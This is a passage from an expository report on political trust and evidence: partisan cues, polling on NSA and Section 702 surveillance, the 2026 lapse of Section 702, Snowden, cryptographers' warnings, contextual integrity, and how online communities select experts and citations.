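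The cue probably had more influence on Cohen's students because the proposal was unfamiliar to them. A much larger experiment had more encouraging results. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested 4,531 American partisans on 24 real policy issues. Some participants read a message with arguments and evidence, some learned that their own party's leader (Trump or Biden) took the opposite position, and some got both.

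The experiment tested whether a leader's position stops people from responding to arguments. Suppose an argument for a policy raises support by 4 points, and news of the leader's opposition lowers it by 8. Compared with people who get neither, people who get both should be 4 points less supportive if they weigh the two separately, and 8 points less supportive if the leader's position makes them ignore the argument.

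The results fitted the first pattern. Leaders' positions often had more effect than the arguments, but the arguments worked about as well when people knew their leader disagreed as when they weren't told the leader's position. Partisans seemed to treat that position as one more piece of information. This agrees with Little and Nunnari's finding that a party's endorsement had no greater effect when people saw it before the reasons for a policy than after them.

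It also helps explain why Republicans could grow more critical of ICE while Trump still supported deportations. A cue from a leader can raise an agency's ratings without making its supporters ignore bad news. But the experiment gave people the arguments. Outside an experiment, someone who knows their leader's position may never read the other side's case. Taber and Lodge's students mostly chose arguments from their own side when they had the choice.

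### Unexpected messengers

If people give weight to their leaders' positions, a leader could also persuade them to accept advice they would normally resist. In KFF's April 2025 poll, 74% of Republicans trusted Trump for vaccine information, almost as many as trusted their own doctor (78%). Among Democrats, 10% trusted Trump and 93% trusted their doctor. A pro-vaccine message from Trump would therefore reach people whom a health official might not.

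In *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023), Larsen and colleagues tested a counter-stereotypical message, meaning one that people wouldn't expect from that messenger. They made a 27-second video from Fox News interviews in which Trump spoke in favour of the COVID-19 vaccine. In October 2021 they spent about $100,000 showing it as a YouTube advertisement in randomly chosen American counties, and compared vaccinations there with those in other counties.

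Counties that got the advertisement had an estimated 103 extra vaccinations on average, or about 104,000 across 1,014 counties, at a cost of less than a dollar per extra vaccination. The experiment measured vaccinations instead of opinions, so expressive responding can't explain the result.

The estimate is uncertain, however. If the advertisement had no effect, chance would still produce an increase at least that large about one time in ten. Researchers usually want stronger evidence before they accept an effect as real, and an effect this small is hard to detect because vaccination rates differ between counties for many other reasons.

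The design also can't show why the advertisement worked, if it did. Republicans may have followed a leader they trusted, or viewers may have found the message more convincing because they didn't expect it from Trump. Some may have needed only a reminder to get vaccinated, which any advertisement could have given them. Showing the same message from a Democrat in some counties and from a doctor in others would help separate these explanations.

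## Why do people distrust officials on privacy and surveillance?

Before the CDC, other American agencies had gained support in one party and lost it in the other when the presidency changed hands. The best-known case is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government. In January 2006, soon after the press revealed that George W. Bush's administration was letting the NSA eavesdrop without court approval, 75% of Republicans called this acceptable and 61% of Democrats called it unacceptable. In June 2013, when Barack Obama was president and a different NSA programme was in the news, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats found that programme acceptable.

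Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013) compares the two results. Acceptance among all Americans had risen only from 51% to 56%, because the parties had moved in opposite directions. The Week's headline, *Americans only care about spying when the other party does it*, gave one popular interpretation, although the article itself offers other explanations.

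### Did people change, or did the question?

The pollsters asked different questions in 2006 and 2013. In 2006 they described the NSA listening to the calls and reading the emails of people suspected of involvement with terrorism, without court approval. In 2013 they described it getting secret court orders to track the calls of millions of Americans. Media Nation's *Debunking the “partisan shifts” on surveillance* (2013) defends the Democrats on these grounds. Someone can consistently object to the NSA listening to calls without court approval and accept it tracking calls under a court order.

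Republicans have a similar defence. The 2006 question was about terrorism suspects and the 2013 question was about millions of ordinary people, so someone could consistently accept the first programme and reject the second.

For *Government Surveillance* (2013), Pew Research Center asked 2,002 adults in July 2013 whether they would favor or oppose the government collecting data, and described the collection differently to different groups. Mentioning court approval raised support by 12 percentage points, and calling the programme part of anti-terrorism efforts raised it by 9. Support was also higher for collecting metadata, such as the time of a call and the numbers involved, than for collecting what was said. It made no difference whether the government was monitoring phone calls or emails. Support ranged from 16% for the least popular description to 41% for the most popular.

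The details had similar effects on Republicans and Democrats, so the experiment can be used to roughly correct the original comparison. Suppose that mentioning courts raised acceptance by 12 points in both parties. Without that effect, acceptance would have risen by 16 points among Democrats instead of 28 (from 36% to 64%), and fallen by 35 points among Republicans instead of 23. Democrats would then look more consistent than in the original comparison, and Republicans less consistent.

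Two Gallup polls make a fairer comparison, because their questions were about the mass collection of records and didn't mention courts. Gallup reported them in *More Americans Disapprove Than Approve of Government Collecting Phone Records* (2006) and *Americans Disapprove of Government Surveillance Programs* (2013). The table shows all four results.

| What the pollsters described | President | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
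|---|---|---|---|
| Listening to terrorism suspects without court approval, 2006 | Bush | 75% | 36% |
| Tracking millions of calls under secret court orders, 2013 | Obama | 52% | 64% |
| A database of phone records, 2006 | Bush | 72% | 20% |
| Logs of phone calls and internet communications, 2013 | Obama | 32% | 49% |

The reversal is larger in the better-matched pair. Republican approval fell by 40 points and Democratic approval rose by 29.

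The two polls are still not perfectly comparable. The 2013 question added internet communications, which may have put off people in both parties. Respondents could also have known from the news that a court had approved the later programme, whereas 54% of Americans in 2006 thought that the phone database definitely or probably broke the law. Republicans may have become less willing to accept emergency measures as the attacks of 11 September 2001 receded, as The Week suggests, but that should have made Democrats less willing too, and they became more willing. Explaining the whole reversal without party loyalty would require a separate reason for each party, with both taking effect between the two polls.

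The reversal wasn't universal, however. The Christian Post gives margins of error in the 2013 Pew poll of 7.9 points for Republicans and 6.4 for Democrats, which are too small to explain the changes but large enough to make their size uncertain. Each poll also questioned different people. A 40-point fall could occur even if 60% of Republicans never changed their minds, and some of it could be a composition effect, as in the CDC polls.

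Many people may not have had a settled opinion to change. In May 2006, three polls taken within a few days asked about the same phone database. Gallup found 43% in favour and Newsweek 41%, but in a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 63% said the database was an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. In Gallup's *Examining Americans' Attitudes About the NSA Surveillance Program*, Frank Newport argues that people seldom have fixed attitudes to unfamiliar subjects. He also thinks partisans tend to assume that a programme is all right if their own president runs it. People in the party-cue experiments similarly used a leader's position as information.

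### Accepting surveillance without believing officials

People can approve of a surveillance programme without trusting the people who run it. Pew Research Center's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013) reports a survey of 1,480 adults in which half approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data and 44% disapproved. But 70% thought the government was using the data for purposes other than investigating terrorism, and 56% thought the courts didn't adequately limit the collection. Although Obama and other senior officials insisted that the government was collecting only metadata, 63% thought it was also collecting the content of calls and emails.

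Democrats were only somewhat more trusting than Republicans, though their party held the presidency. Six in ten Democrats thought the data had other uses, compared with 78% of Republicans, and 58% thought the government was collecting content, compared with 64%. Among Americans who thought the government had listened to their own calls or read their own emails, 40% still approved of the programme.

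Party seems to affect whether people will tolerate surveillance more than whether they believe what officials say about it. A Democrat who answered "acceptable" in 2013 may have doubted the official account but thought the risk worth taking with Obama in charge. In the terms used earlier, that person would have accepted the NSA's governing authority without giving it much epistemic authority.

Trust can also fall without a change of president. Between October 2010 and July 2013, while Obama was in office, the share of Americans who worried more that anti-terrorism policies restricted civil liberties than that they did too little to protect the country rose from 32% to 47%. It rose by 18 points among Republicans and 9 among Democrats. It rose most among supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed Obama, from 20% to 55%.

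In 2011, 49% of Americans favoured letting the government listen without a warrant to phone calls made outside the United States. When the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked again in 2023, 28% did. A Democrat was president both times, so a change in the president's party can't explain the fall.

### The fight over Section 702

The American dispute in 2026 is about Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies make phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that officials submit general rules for choosing targets and handling data to a special court, which can approve them for up to a year at a time. The agencies don't need a separate court order for each target.

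Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) doesn't allow agencies to target Americans, but when an American emails a target, the message ends up in the database too. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can then search the database for that American's messages without a warrant. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. In 2024, Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval rules for these searches into law.

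Critics had evidence that the FBI had abused its access. A court opinion that the government released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches over several years, including searches for people arrested at racial justice protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol and donors to a congressional campaign. Both the left and the right could therefore point to victims on their own side.

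In June 2026, Senate leaders from both parties seemed close to agreeing a long extension of a surveillance program. Then Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, the federal housing finance regulator, as acting director of national intelligence, a post that oversees the country's 18 intelligence agencies. Pulte had no background in intelligence, and the previous year he had accused several of Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud and referred them to the Justice Department. The deal collapsed when seven Republican senators joined nearly all the Democrats in blocking the extension (Cappelletti, Jalonick and Tucker, 2026, *Republican senators warn surveillance program may lapse after Trump intel pick backlash*).

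The House then rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, with seven Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans against, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, said they would not negotiate again until Trump reversed the choice of Pulte. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the law, compared giving Pulte access to the data to putting "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old".

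The Democrats and the Republican rebels mostly had different objections. Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) reports that several Republican senators also opposed Pulte's appointment, but that Rand Paul was among those who wanted changes to the law itself. In the House, the Republican Thomas Massie objected to the FBI's warrantless searches. The totals alone don't show that the 218 people held different opinions.

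Democrats who had supported the law until Trump chose Pulte were not necessarily showing partisan distrust, because the danger of a surveillance power depends on who holds it. Their judgement would be a double standard if they would have accepted an equally unqualified director from their own party, but this episode can't show whether they would have.

Trump's change of position is harder to explain. In April 2024, as a candidate, he urged Congress to "KILL FISA" because the FBI had used the act to spy on a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, though that surveillance relied on a part of the act other than Section 702. In June 2026, as president, he said that the military "desperately needs FISA 702", in a statement quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026).

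Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the collection continued. The court had approved the programme for another year in March, and the law lets such approvals remain in force until they expire, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

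By November, Himes and his Senate counterpart, Mark Warner, were trying to restore the law before the new Congress meets in January. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long campaigned for a warrant requirement, was resisting them. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, notes that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the law if Congress waited. Supporters hoped to add the extension to the annual defence bill, but by mid-November negotiators hadn't settled whether to include it.

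### Objecting under every president

Some critics have opposed these powers whoever was in office. Under Bush, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued AT&T in 2006 for helping the NSA, and sued the NSA itself in 2008. It sued the NSA again under Obama in 2013. In June 2026, under Trump, it argued that Congress should either add a warrant requirement to Section 702 or let it lapse. In November, the EFF and more than 25 other groups asked Congress not to slip an extension into the defence bill.

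At the height of the argument over Pulte, the privacy group EPIC (2026) took the same line in a one-page briefing, telling Congress that the law needs reform "Beyond Pulte". On this view, a law should be safe even when the worst person who might use it does so, and a bad appointment only exposes an existing fault. A Democrat who supported the law in 2024 might reply that no law is safe with a bad enough official in charge, and that Congress should confirm better officials.

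Some technology sites also blame both parties. In 2013, Techdirt's *Majority Of Americans Okay With NSA Dragnet* called the reversal an indictment of the two-party system, in which "the only thing that changes is the party affiliation of the indignant". The forum members described earlier might well agree. Party cues explain the reversal in national polls much better than they explain the views of people who dislike surveillance under every government.

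Privacy groups can consistently oppose surveillance laws without being right. Because their purpose is to defend privacy, they would probably object to most such laws, good or bad, so their objection alone is weak evidence against a particular law. An agency's assurance that something is safe is also weak evidence if the agency would give it whatever the facts. Both may still have good arguments, which readers can judge separately.

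### Secrecy, self-interest and false statements

People have at least three reasons to distrust intelligence officials, regardless of party. Officials hold evidence that outsiders can't see, they benefit from the powers they defend, and some of them have misled the public. The Snowden disclosures illustrate all three.

In June 2013 The Guardian and The Washington Post began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The first was a court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls, including calls within the United States. Other documents described how the agency obtained emails and other messages from internet companies under Section 702.

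At a public hearing three months earlier, Wyden had asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." He later apologised for the answer and called it "clearly erroneous". Wyden already knew about the programme from secret briefings but couldn't say so, and the public learned that the answer was false only because Snowden broke the law. The exchange is unusually direct evidence that a senior official would give a false answer about a secret programme.

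Officials then defended the programmes by saying they had helped to disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots around the world. Most Americans seem to have accepted that the programmes helped to prevent attacks. In a Pew Research Center (2013) survey that June, 53% said the data collection had done so and 41% said it hadn't.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body with access to the secret files, checked the claim. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. But its second report, in July 2014, concluded that collection under Section 702 had been valuable in fighting terrorism. Neither believing officials about both programmes nor disbelieving them about both would have been right, and outsiders had no good way to tell the two claims apart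 until somebody independent read the files.

Outsiders still can't check some of what officials say about surveillance. The government says, for example, that more than 60% of the articles or information in the president's daily intelligence briefing depends on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). That figure also doesn't bear directly on the main dispute, because it covers everything the agencies collect about foreigners, while critics want a warrant only for searches of Americans' messages. The court approved the programme in March, but its order was still secret in late June, although the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked officials to publish it.

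One official warning in 2026 was easier to check. Two Republican committee chairmen told the government to prepare for a possible "significant gap" in intelligence if Section 702 lapsed. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) said surveillance would continue under the court's existing approval. Himes thought judges might disagree, and said the question had never come before a court. The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, called the law clear and the threat of long litigation "a red herring". A 2008 ruling supports the center's view, because the special court decided that orders under an earlier surveillance law survived that law's expiry.

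The critics have been right about this so far. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a larger warning, that losing these powers would put American forces at greater risk. That warning is still untested because, despite the lapse, the agencies haven't lost the powers yet.

False statements by American intelligence officials are also weak evidence about other officials. Clapper's answer is good reason to doubt what an American intelligence chief says about secret programmes, and some reason to doubt the head of a similar agency elsewhere. It is little help in judging whether encryption is slowing a child abuse investigation in Denmark. However, the police chiefs who make that complaint hold case files that outsiders can't see.

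### Trusting other experts

People who dismiss officials on surveillance often rely on other experts instead. The 594 researchers who wrote to the European Union about Chat Control belong to a long tradition. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), fifteen cryptographers and security specialists, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, examined the demand that companies keep a way for the authorities to read encrypted messages. They raised three technical objections:

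- Companies would have to give up good practices such as forward secrecy, which means using temporary keys so that a thief who steals a key today can't read yesterday's messages.
- The extra access would make systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws.
- Whoever held the keys would become an attractive target for criminals and foreign spies.

The last objection looked stronger after 2024, when American officials said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into the networks of several telephone companies. Among other things, the hackers copied information that the police had requested under court orders. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then advised people at high risk, such as senior officials, to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. The FBI continued to ask for encryption that would still let companies obey court orders.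 A forum member could therefore quote one federal agency against another without rejecting the government as a whole.

Laypeople have good reasons to trust cryptographers on this question. Cryptographers publish their designs and invite rivals to break them, so people who can't follow the mathematics can still see that many skilled people have looked for mistakes. Their warnings about weak systems sometimes come true in public, which gives them the kind of track record Goldman recommends checking.

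The NSA employs cryptographers too, and its record shows why expertise isn't enough. It promoted a method of generating random numbers that became a US government standard in 2006. Independent researchers warned in 2007 that whoever had designed the method might be able to predict its output, and so break encryption that depended on it. After Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had worked to weaken standards, the government's standards institute advised people in 2013 to stop using the method. The agency's mathematicians understood the subject at least as well as their critics, but outsiders had no reason to think the agency wanted to help them keep secrets, so it fell short of Jäger's functional definition of epistemic authority.

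### Who receives the information?

Many people who distrust the police with their data will give it to a doctor. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offers an explanation in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and later work. She argues that privacy means information moves in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it, not that it stays secret. In her account, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on five things: whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it moves.

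A patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence. The patient probably won't mind if the doctor tells a specialist. But if the doctor sells the information to the patient's employer, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the patient has reason to complain even though the information is accurate and the doctor is competent.

Pew's wording experiment fits this account fairly well. Support rose when the question described collecting metadata instead of content, and when it added a court to the terms. Switching between phone calls and emails, which doesn't change who receives the information or why, had no effect. In the separate survey, 71% of people who thought the government used the data only to investigate terrorism approved of the programme, compared with 43% of those who thought it had other uses. This is weaker evidence, since people who liked the programme may have assumed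 the best about it.

The dispute over Section 702 is similar. A company hands over messages so that agencies can learn about foreigners, and the FBI may then search them for information about an American. A voter could consistently support the collection and oppose the search. Nissenbaum's account also draws attention to people the American debate tends to leave out. As *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out, even the warrant requirement that reformers want would protect only Americans, so the agencies could still search anyone else's messages without one.

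Contact-tracing apps, which governments introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic to warn people who had been near an infected person, tested these distinctions. In April 2020 about 300 scientists signed a statement that supported such apps but warned against designs that could become surveillance tools. They preferred apps that stored the record of contacts on each person's phone rather than in a central database. The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, published ten requirements for an acceptable app instead of rejecting the idea. Germany's government dropped its plan for a central database later that month.

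These critics accepted what epidemiologists said about how the virus spread but argued about who should receive the data. A reader who saw only their objections might have thought they doubted the pandemic.

Singapore's experience suggests that the worry about new recipients was reasonable, even for people who trusted officials on epidemiology. The government had said it would use data from its TraceTogether app only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and had already done so in a murder case. The government then passed a law limiting police access to investigations of serious crimes.

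Contextual integrity only partly defends privacy communities. It can explain why someone objects to the police receiving a message, but it can't show that the police are wrong when they say they need it. Nissenbaum also allows that a new flow of information can be justified if it serves important values better than the old custom did, a possibility that forum members overlook when they treat every new use of data as a violation.

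### Distrusting the powerful

Another possibility is that some people distrust officials simply because they are powerful. Roland Imhoff, Pia Lamberty and Olivier Klein tested this in *Using Power as a Negative Cue* (2018). They measured conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to suspect that powerful groups are secretly plotting, and asked people how credible they found various sources of claims about history. One study of 275 people looked for correlations, and three experiments with 884 people in total varied how powerful the source was.

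The more people leaned towards conspiracy thinking, the less credible they found powerful sources and the more credible they found powerless ones. This was separate from any wish to think well of their own group. People usually treat high standing as a sign that a source is knowledgeable, so those with a strong conspiracy mentality were interpreting it differently, or even as a reason for doubt.

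Imhoff and colleagues asked about history, where a powerful source has little direct stake in the answer, or at least less than a spy agency has in a surveillance law. Doubting an intelligence chief who is asking for more power is different, because the chief benefits if people agree. Someone who trusts sources less because they are powerful would also doubt the chief about the date of a battle.

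That difference suggests a test for forums. A member with a general suspicion of power should distrust health agencies, central banks and large technology companies about as much as the police. A member who cites official epidemiologists on vaccines and takes the federal cybersecurity agency's advice on encryption doesn't fit that description. One who rejects the police on encryption, the health authorities on vaccines and the space agency on the moon landings fits it well, and is arguably less selective than the forum's other sceptics.

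The two kinds of member may be hard to tell apart in a thread about surveillance, where both will say that the government lies and both can quote Snowden's documents. They respond differently only when an official makes a well-supported claim or a powerless source makes a poorly supported one, and a privacy forum may seldom discuss either.

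## How do online communities choose their experts and evidence?

People who dismiss officials still have to get their facts from somebody, and other forum members can help them choose a source. The most direct evidence on how this happens comes from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook, mostly in English and mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Unlike the surveys, it records what people in online communities did, though it usually can't show what they privately believed.

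### The same research, sorted two ways

*Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses* (Beers, Nguyễn and colleagues, 2023) compared how scientists and popular communicators used research on whether masks slow the spread of COVID-19. Popular communicators included anyone who explained the research to the public, from university hospitals and journalists to anonymous Twitter users and conspiracy theorists.

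For the scientists, the researchers collected 2,426 references from about 80 of the most cited papers on masks from the pandemic's first year. For the communicators, they gathered 5.1 million posts from Twitter arguments about masks in the replies to American state governors. From the links shared more than 100 times, they kept 81 articles, videos and threads about whether masks work, of which 40 were critical of masks and 41 were favourable or neutral. The 81 items contained 1,496 citations.

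The researchers then looked at which papers often appeared together in reference lists. The scientists' references fell into three groups: the physics of mask materials, the epidemiology of COVID-19, and older public health studies in places such as hospitals and households. Most papers in each group suggested that masks work. The communicators cited much of the same research, but their references fell into two main groups, one for masks and one against. A paper on mask fabrics usually appeared with other references that supported the same side, whatever their subject.

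Beers and colleagues also counted negative citations, which tell readers to at least partly disregard the cited work. These made up 1.3% of the scientists' citations, 4% of those on neutral or pro-mask sites and 9% of those on anti-mask sites. A rate of 9% wouldn't be unusual in a scientific field, since earlier estimates for science in general range from 2% to 15%. But the scientists mostly criticised a few papers with weak methods, whichever side the papers supported, while several anti-mask sites had whole sections refuting research that favoured masks.

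Both scientists and communicators cited a study by Leung and colleagues, on how well surgical masks stop people from breathing out viruses, more than any other paper. Pro-mask sites tended to quote a sentence from its abstract, which says that masks could prevent people with symptoms from passing on coronaviruses and influenza. Anti-mask sites quoted a sentence from the discussion, which says that masks reduce the influenza virus in droplets but not in aerosols, the finer particles that hang in the air. The sentence from the discussion is about influenza, but because COVID-19 spreads through aerosols, someone who saw only that quotation would think the study had found masks useless against COVID-19. Both quotations are accurate, so a reader who checked either one would find it in the paper and might not read further.

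Some quotations were more misleading. Long and colleagues reviewed trials that compared surgical masks with N95 respirators, which fit more tightly, and found no significant difference in how well they prevented influenza. Three anti-mask sites quoted this finding without explaining that both groups wore masks. The comparison therefore could not show whether wearing a mask is better than wearing none.

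A community can also cite an expert's finding while ignoring the expert's own views. In 2015 Raina MacIntyre and colleagues published a trial in which they warned against cloth masks in hospitals. MacIntyre then published at least ten papers supporting masks in two years of the pandemic, including one that offered an explanation for the earlier result. Opponents of masks went on citing the 2015 trial, which reached Tucker Carlson's television programme in 2021 and, a year later, a legal brief that helped to end the federal mask mandate on public transport.

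The pro-mask sites also chose papers for their conclusions, so neither side read the research neutrally. Beers and colleagues argue that the pro-mask selection still deserves more trust. The journalists, scientists and agencies behind it work under peer review and other formal checks, which few of the anti-mask communicators do. Elizabeth Anderson's test of whether experts are accountable to other experts would lead to the same conclusion. The pro-mask selection also agreed with most of the scientists' references.

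On Twitter, papers in the anti-mask group got about 124,000 shares and those in the pro-mask group about 76,000, counting a paper once each time someone shared a link that cited it approvingly. The figures come from people arguing under governors' announcements, who are probably angrier about mask rules than other Twitter users. Only one researcher judged which citations were negative.

### Rejecting the consensus, keeping the credentials

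Communities that reject a scientific consensus often find scientists who share their view. Harris, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived experts are prevalent and influential within an antivaccine community on Twitter*, studied 4.2 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from April 2021. They linked accounts that the same people had repeatedly retweeted, and found two large communities, one mostly for the vaccines and one mostly against them. They defined perceived experts as people whose names or profiles displayed medical or scientific credentials, genuine or not.

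Perceived experts made up 17.2% of individual English-language users in the pro-vaccine community and 9.8%, or 185 people, in the anti-vaccine one. In both, they shared links to academic research more often than other users did. Among users without credentials, those in the anti-vaccine community shared academic links more often than those in the pro-vaccine community. But about 30% of anti-vaccine users, with or without credentials, had also shared at least one source that often fails fact checks, compared with fewer than 1% of pro-vaccine users.

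Harris and colleagues tested whether credentials attract attention by comparing perceived experts with users who had no credentials but were otherwise similar, for example in their number of followers. In the anti-vaccine community, a perceived expert's typical post was 1.43 times as likely to get retweets as a similar user's, with a plausible range of 1.02 to 1.99. The researchers had expected credentials to count for more among vaccine opponents, because a doctor who opposes vaccines is surprising, but they found no significant difference between the anti-vaccine and pro-vaccine communities. People who reject the medical establishment still seem to be impressed by a medical degree, at least when its holder agrees with them. However, the comparison couldn't fully rule out that doctors simply write more interesting posts about vaccines.

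Other communities prefer to do the analysis themselves. For *Viral Visualizations* (2021), Lee, Yang and colleagues spent six months of 2020 observing five American Facebook groups that opposed mask rules, each with 10,000 to 300,000 followers. Members downloaded official figures, drew their own charts and argued about whether to show total deaths or deaths per head. Experienced members taught newcomers how to find and read the data. Lee and colleagues conclude that these groups saw science as a process that anyone can take part in, not as an institution, and trusted an analysis only if they could repeat it.

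That can be a reasonable demand. In Texas, local officials who examined the state's figures found a backlog of unaudited tests that was distorting the infection rate, and the state brought in a team to investigate. However, the groups didn't apply the standard evenly. Members rarely shared mainstream charts, and usually did so only when a chart supported their view or when they wanted to show how somebody had manipulated the data. Many also displayed their own doctorates and scientific publications. Some cited Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, on whether lockdowns save lives.

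Because the study followed groups rather than individuals, the members who asked a health department for its raw data may not be the ones who took a laureate's word. The apparent double standard could therefore be a composition effect.

A community can describe research mostly accurately and still mislead. Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", are men who blame women and society for their lack of romantic success. Their wiki has a page of about 117,000 words called the Scientific Blackpill, which argues that looks and genes decide everything. In *Red Flags and Cherry Picking* (2026), Chen, Leitch and colleagues checked the page's 578 sources and found that 68% were peer-reviewed articles. The page usually described the research accurately or partly accurately. Most of the distortion came from omitting context, overgeneralising or using loaded language.

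One wiki entry cites a survey of first-year students at an American university, in which 28% of Asian-American students had never been kissed, compared with 7% to 11% of white, black and Latino students. The entry reports these numbers correctly but calls being Asian a "primary predictor" of never having been kissed, which the survey doesn't show. Elsewhere the page gives a fairly accurate 311-word summary of a paper about sexual desire in couples, then adds 1,010 words of speculation about women getting bored. A reader who checked the summary and found it accurate might trust the speculation too.

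Three accounts wrote about 90% of the page, so other members may not share its reading of the research. Chen and colleagues think such pages help radicalise vulnerable readers, but they studied the text and its sources, not the readers.

### Four kinds of community cue

A new member of a forum seldom finds a written list of trusted sources. They learn from community cues, the signals about what to believe that come from votes, moderators and respected members. These cues can narrow what members see and whom they trust in four steps:

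1. Votes move some comments to the top of a thread and others out of sight.
2. Moderators remove posts, ban accounts and decide which kinds of source members may use.
3. Regulars gain status, and newcomers copy the sources and arguments that earned it.
4. Members who disagree get tired of losing arguments and leave, which makes the next round of votes more one-sided.

A visible sign of expertise can be good evidence of it. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, members vote on each other's questions and answers. The votes add up to a reputation score, which is a public sign of expertise and unlocks privileges such as editing. Programmers can run the code in an answer to see if it works, so a high score probably reflects some expertise. When members can't check whether answers are right, a high score may mostly show that they liked the answers.

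Moderation can have a large effect even where members don't vote on posts. One of the Facebook groups in *Viral Visualizations* banned members from sharing anything they hadn't made themselves, so that discussion could be "guided solely by the data". The rule encouraged people to learn how to handle data, but it also kept out most of what epidemiologists had written. Some administrators also stopped reading the news so that mainstream models wouldn't influence their own analysis.

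In the same groups, members gained status by finding, criticising and charting data, and helping others do so. Prominent members then shared the best charts with larger audiences. Newcomers who wanted respect had good reason to learn statistics, but less reason to learn them from people who supported mask rules.

A community can become more extreme when members leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 600 of a forum's 1,000 members distrust the police. If 250 of the other 400 leave, the share who distrust the police rises from 60% to 80%.

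Something like this may have happened among vaccine opponents. *Psycho-linguistic differences among competing vaccination communities on social media* (2021) maps who retweeted whom among about 78,000 Twitter accounts. Once mass vaccination began, the anti-vaccine community lost members and became more tightly knit, while the pro-vaccine community grew and became looser. The retweets don't show whether the people who left had changed their minds, lost interest or moved elsewhere. Twitter banned six of the ten most retweeted anti-vaccine accounts, so some did not leave by choice.

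### What a single vote can do

Votes are the easiest of these cues to test because researchers can add them at random. Without randomisation, a comment might have a high score simply because it is good. In the best-known experiment, published in 2013 as *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave some new comments on a social news site an up-vote, some a down-vote and others nothing, then compared the final scores.

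A fake early up-vote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. Fake down-votes had no clear overall effect, because some people added their own down-votes while others corrected the score. In Taylor (2013), *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, one of the researchers says the team also checked whether the fake votes had merely attracted a different kind of voter. They found little sign of this and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion of the comment.

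Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar study of about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments on Reddit. They compared final scores four days later, after subtracting their own votes.

| Experiment | Effect of an added up-vote | Effect of an added down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | 25% higher | No clear change |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
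| Glenski and Weninger, comments | No clear change | 37% lower |

The two sites ordered comments differently, which may explain why down-votes had different effects on them. Reddit's ranking depends on scores, so an early down-vote can move a comment down the page before other users have a chance to up-vote it. The site in the 2013 experiment didn't rank comments by score. If that is the reason, a lower score on Reddit partly reflects fewer people seeing the comment, rather than more people disliking it. Reddit averages are also rough because a few very popular posts strongly affect them.

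On a forum that dislikes the police, one hostile member could push a well-informed defence of them down the page before most members had read it. Later readers would see a thread with no good arguments for the police and might reasonably think there weren't any.

*How might a dislike option affect how people evaluate and engage*, a preprint, reports experiments that measured belief directly rather than relying on vote scores. People found a news post slightly more believable when others had endorsed it, but whether the post was true had a much larger effect.

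Votes could also influence who becomes a regular. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen Stack Overflow questions one or two anonymous up-votes and followed 22,856 users. Within four weeks, 18.4% of those who received a vote had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of those who received none. A second vote made no further difference. Much of the effect on answering seems to have come from visibility, because an up-voted question was more likely to get a helpful reply, and people who got help went on to help others.

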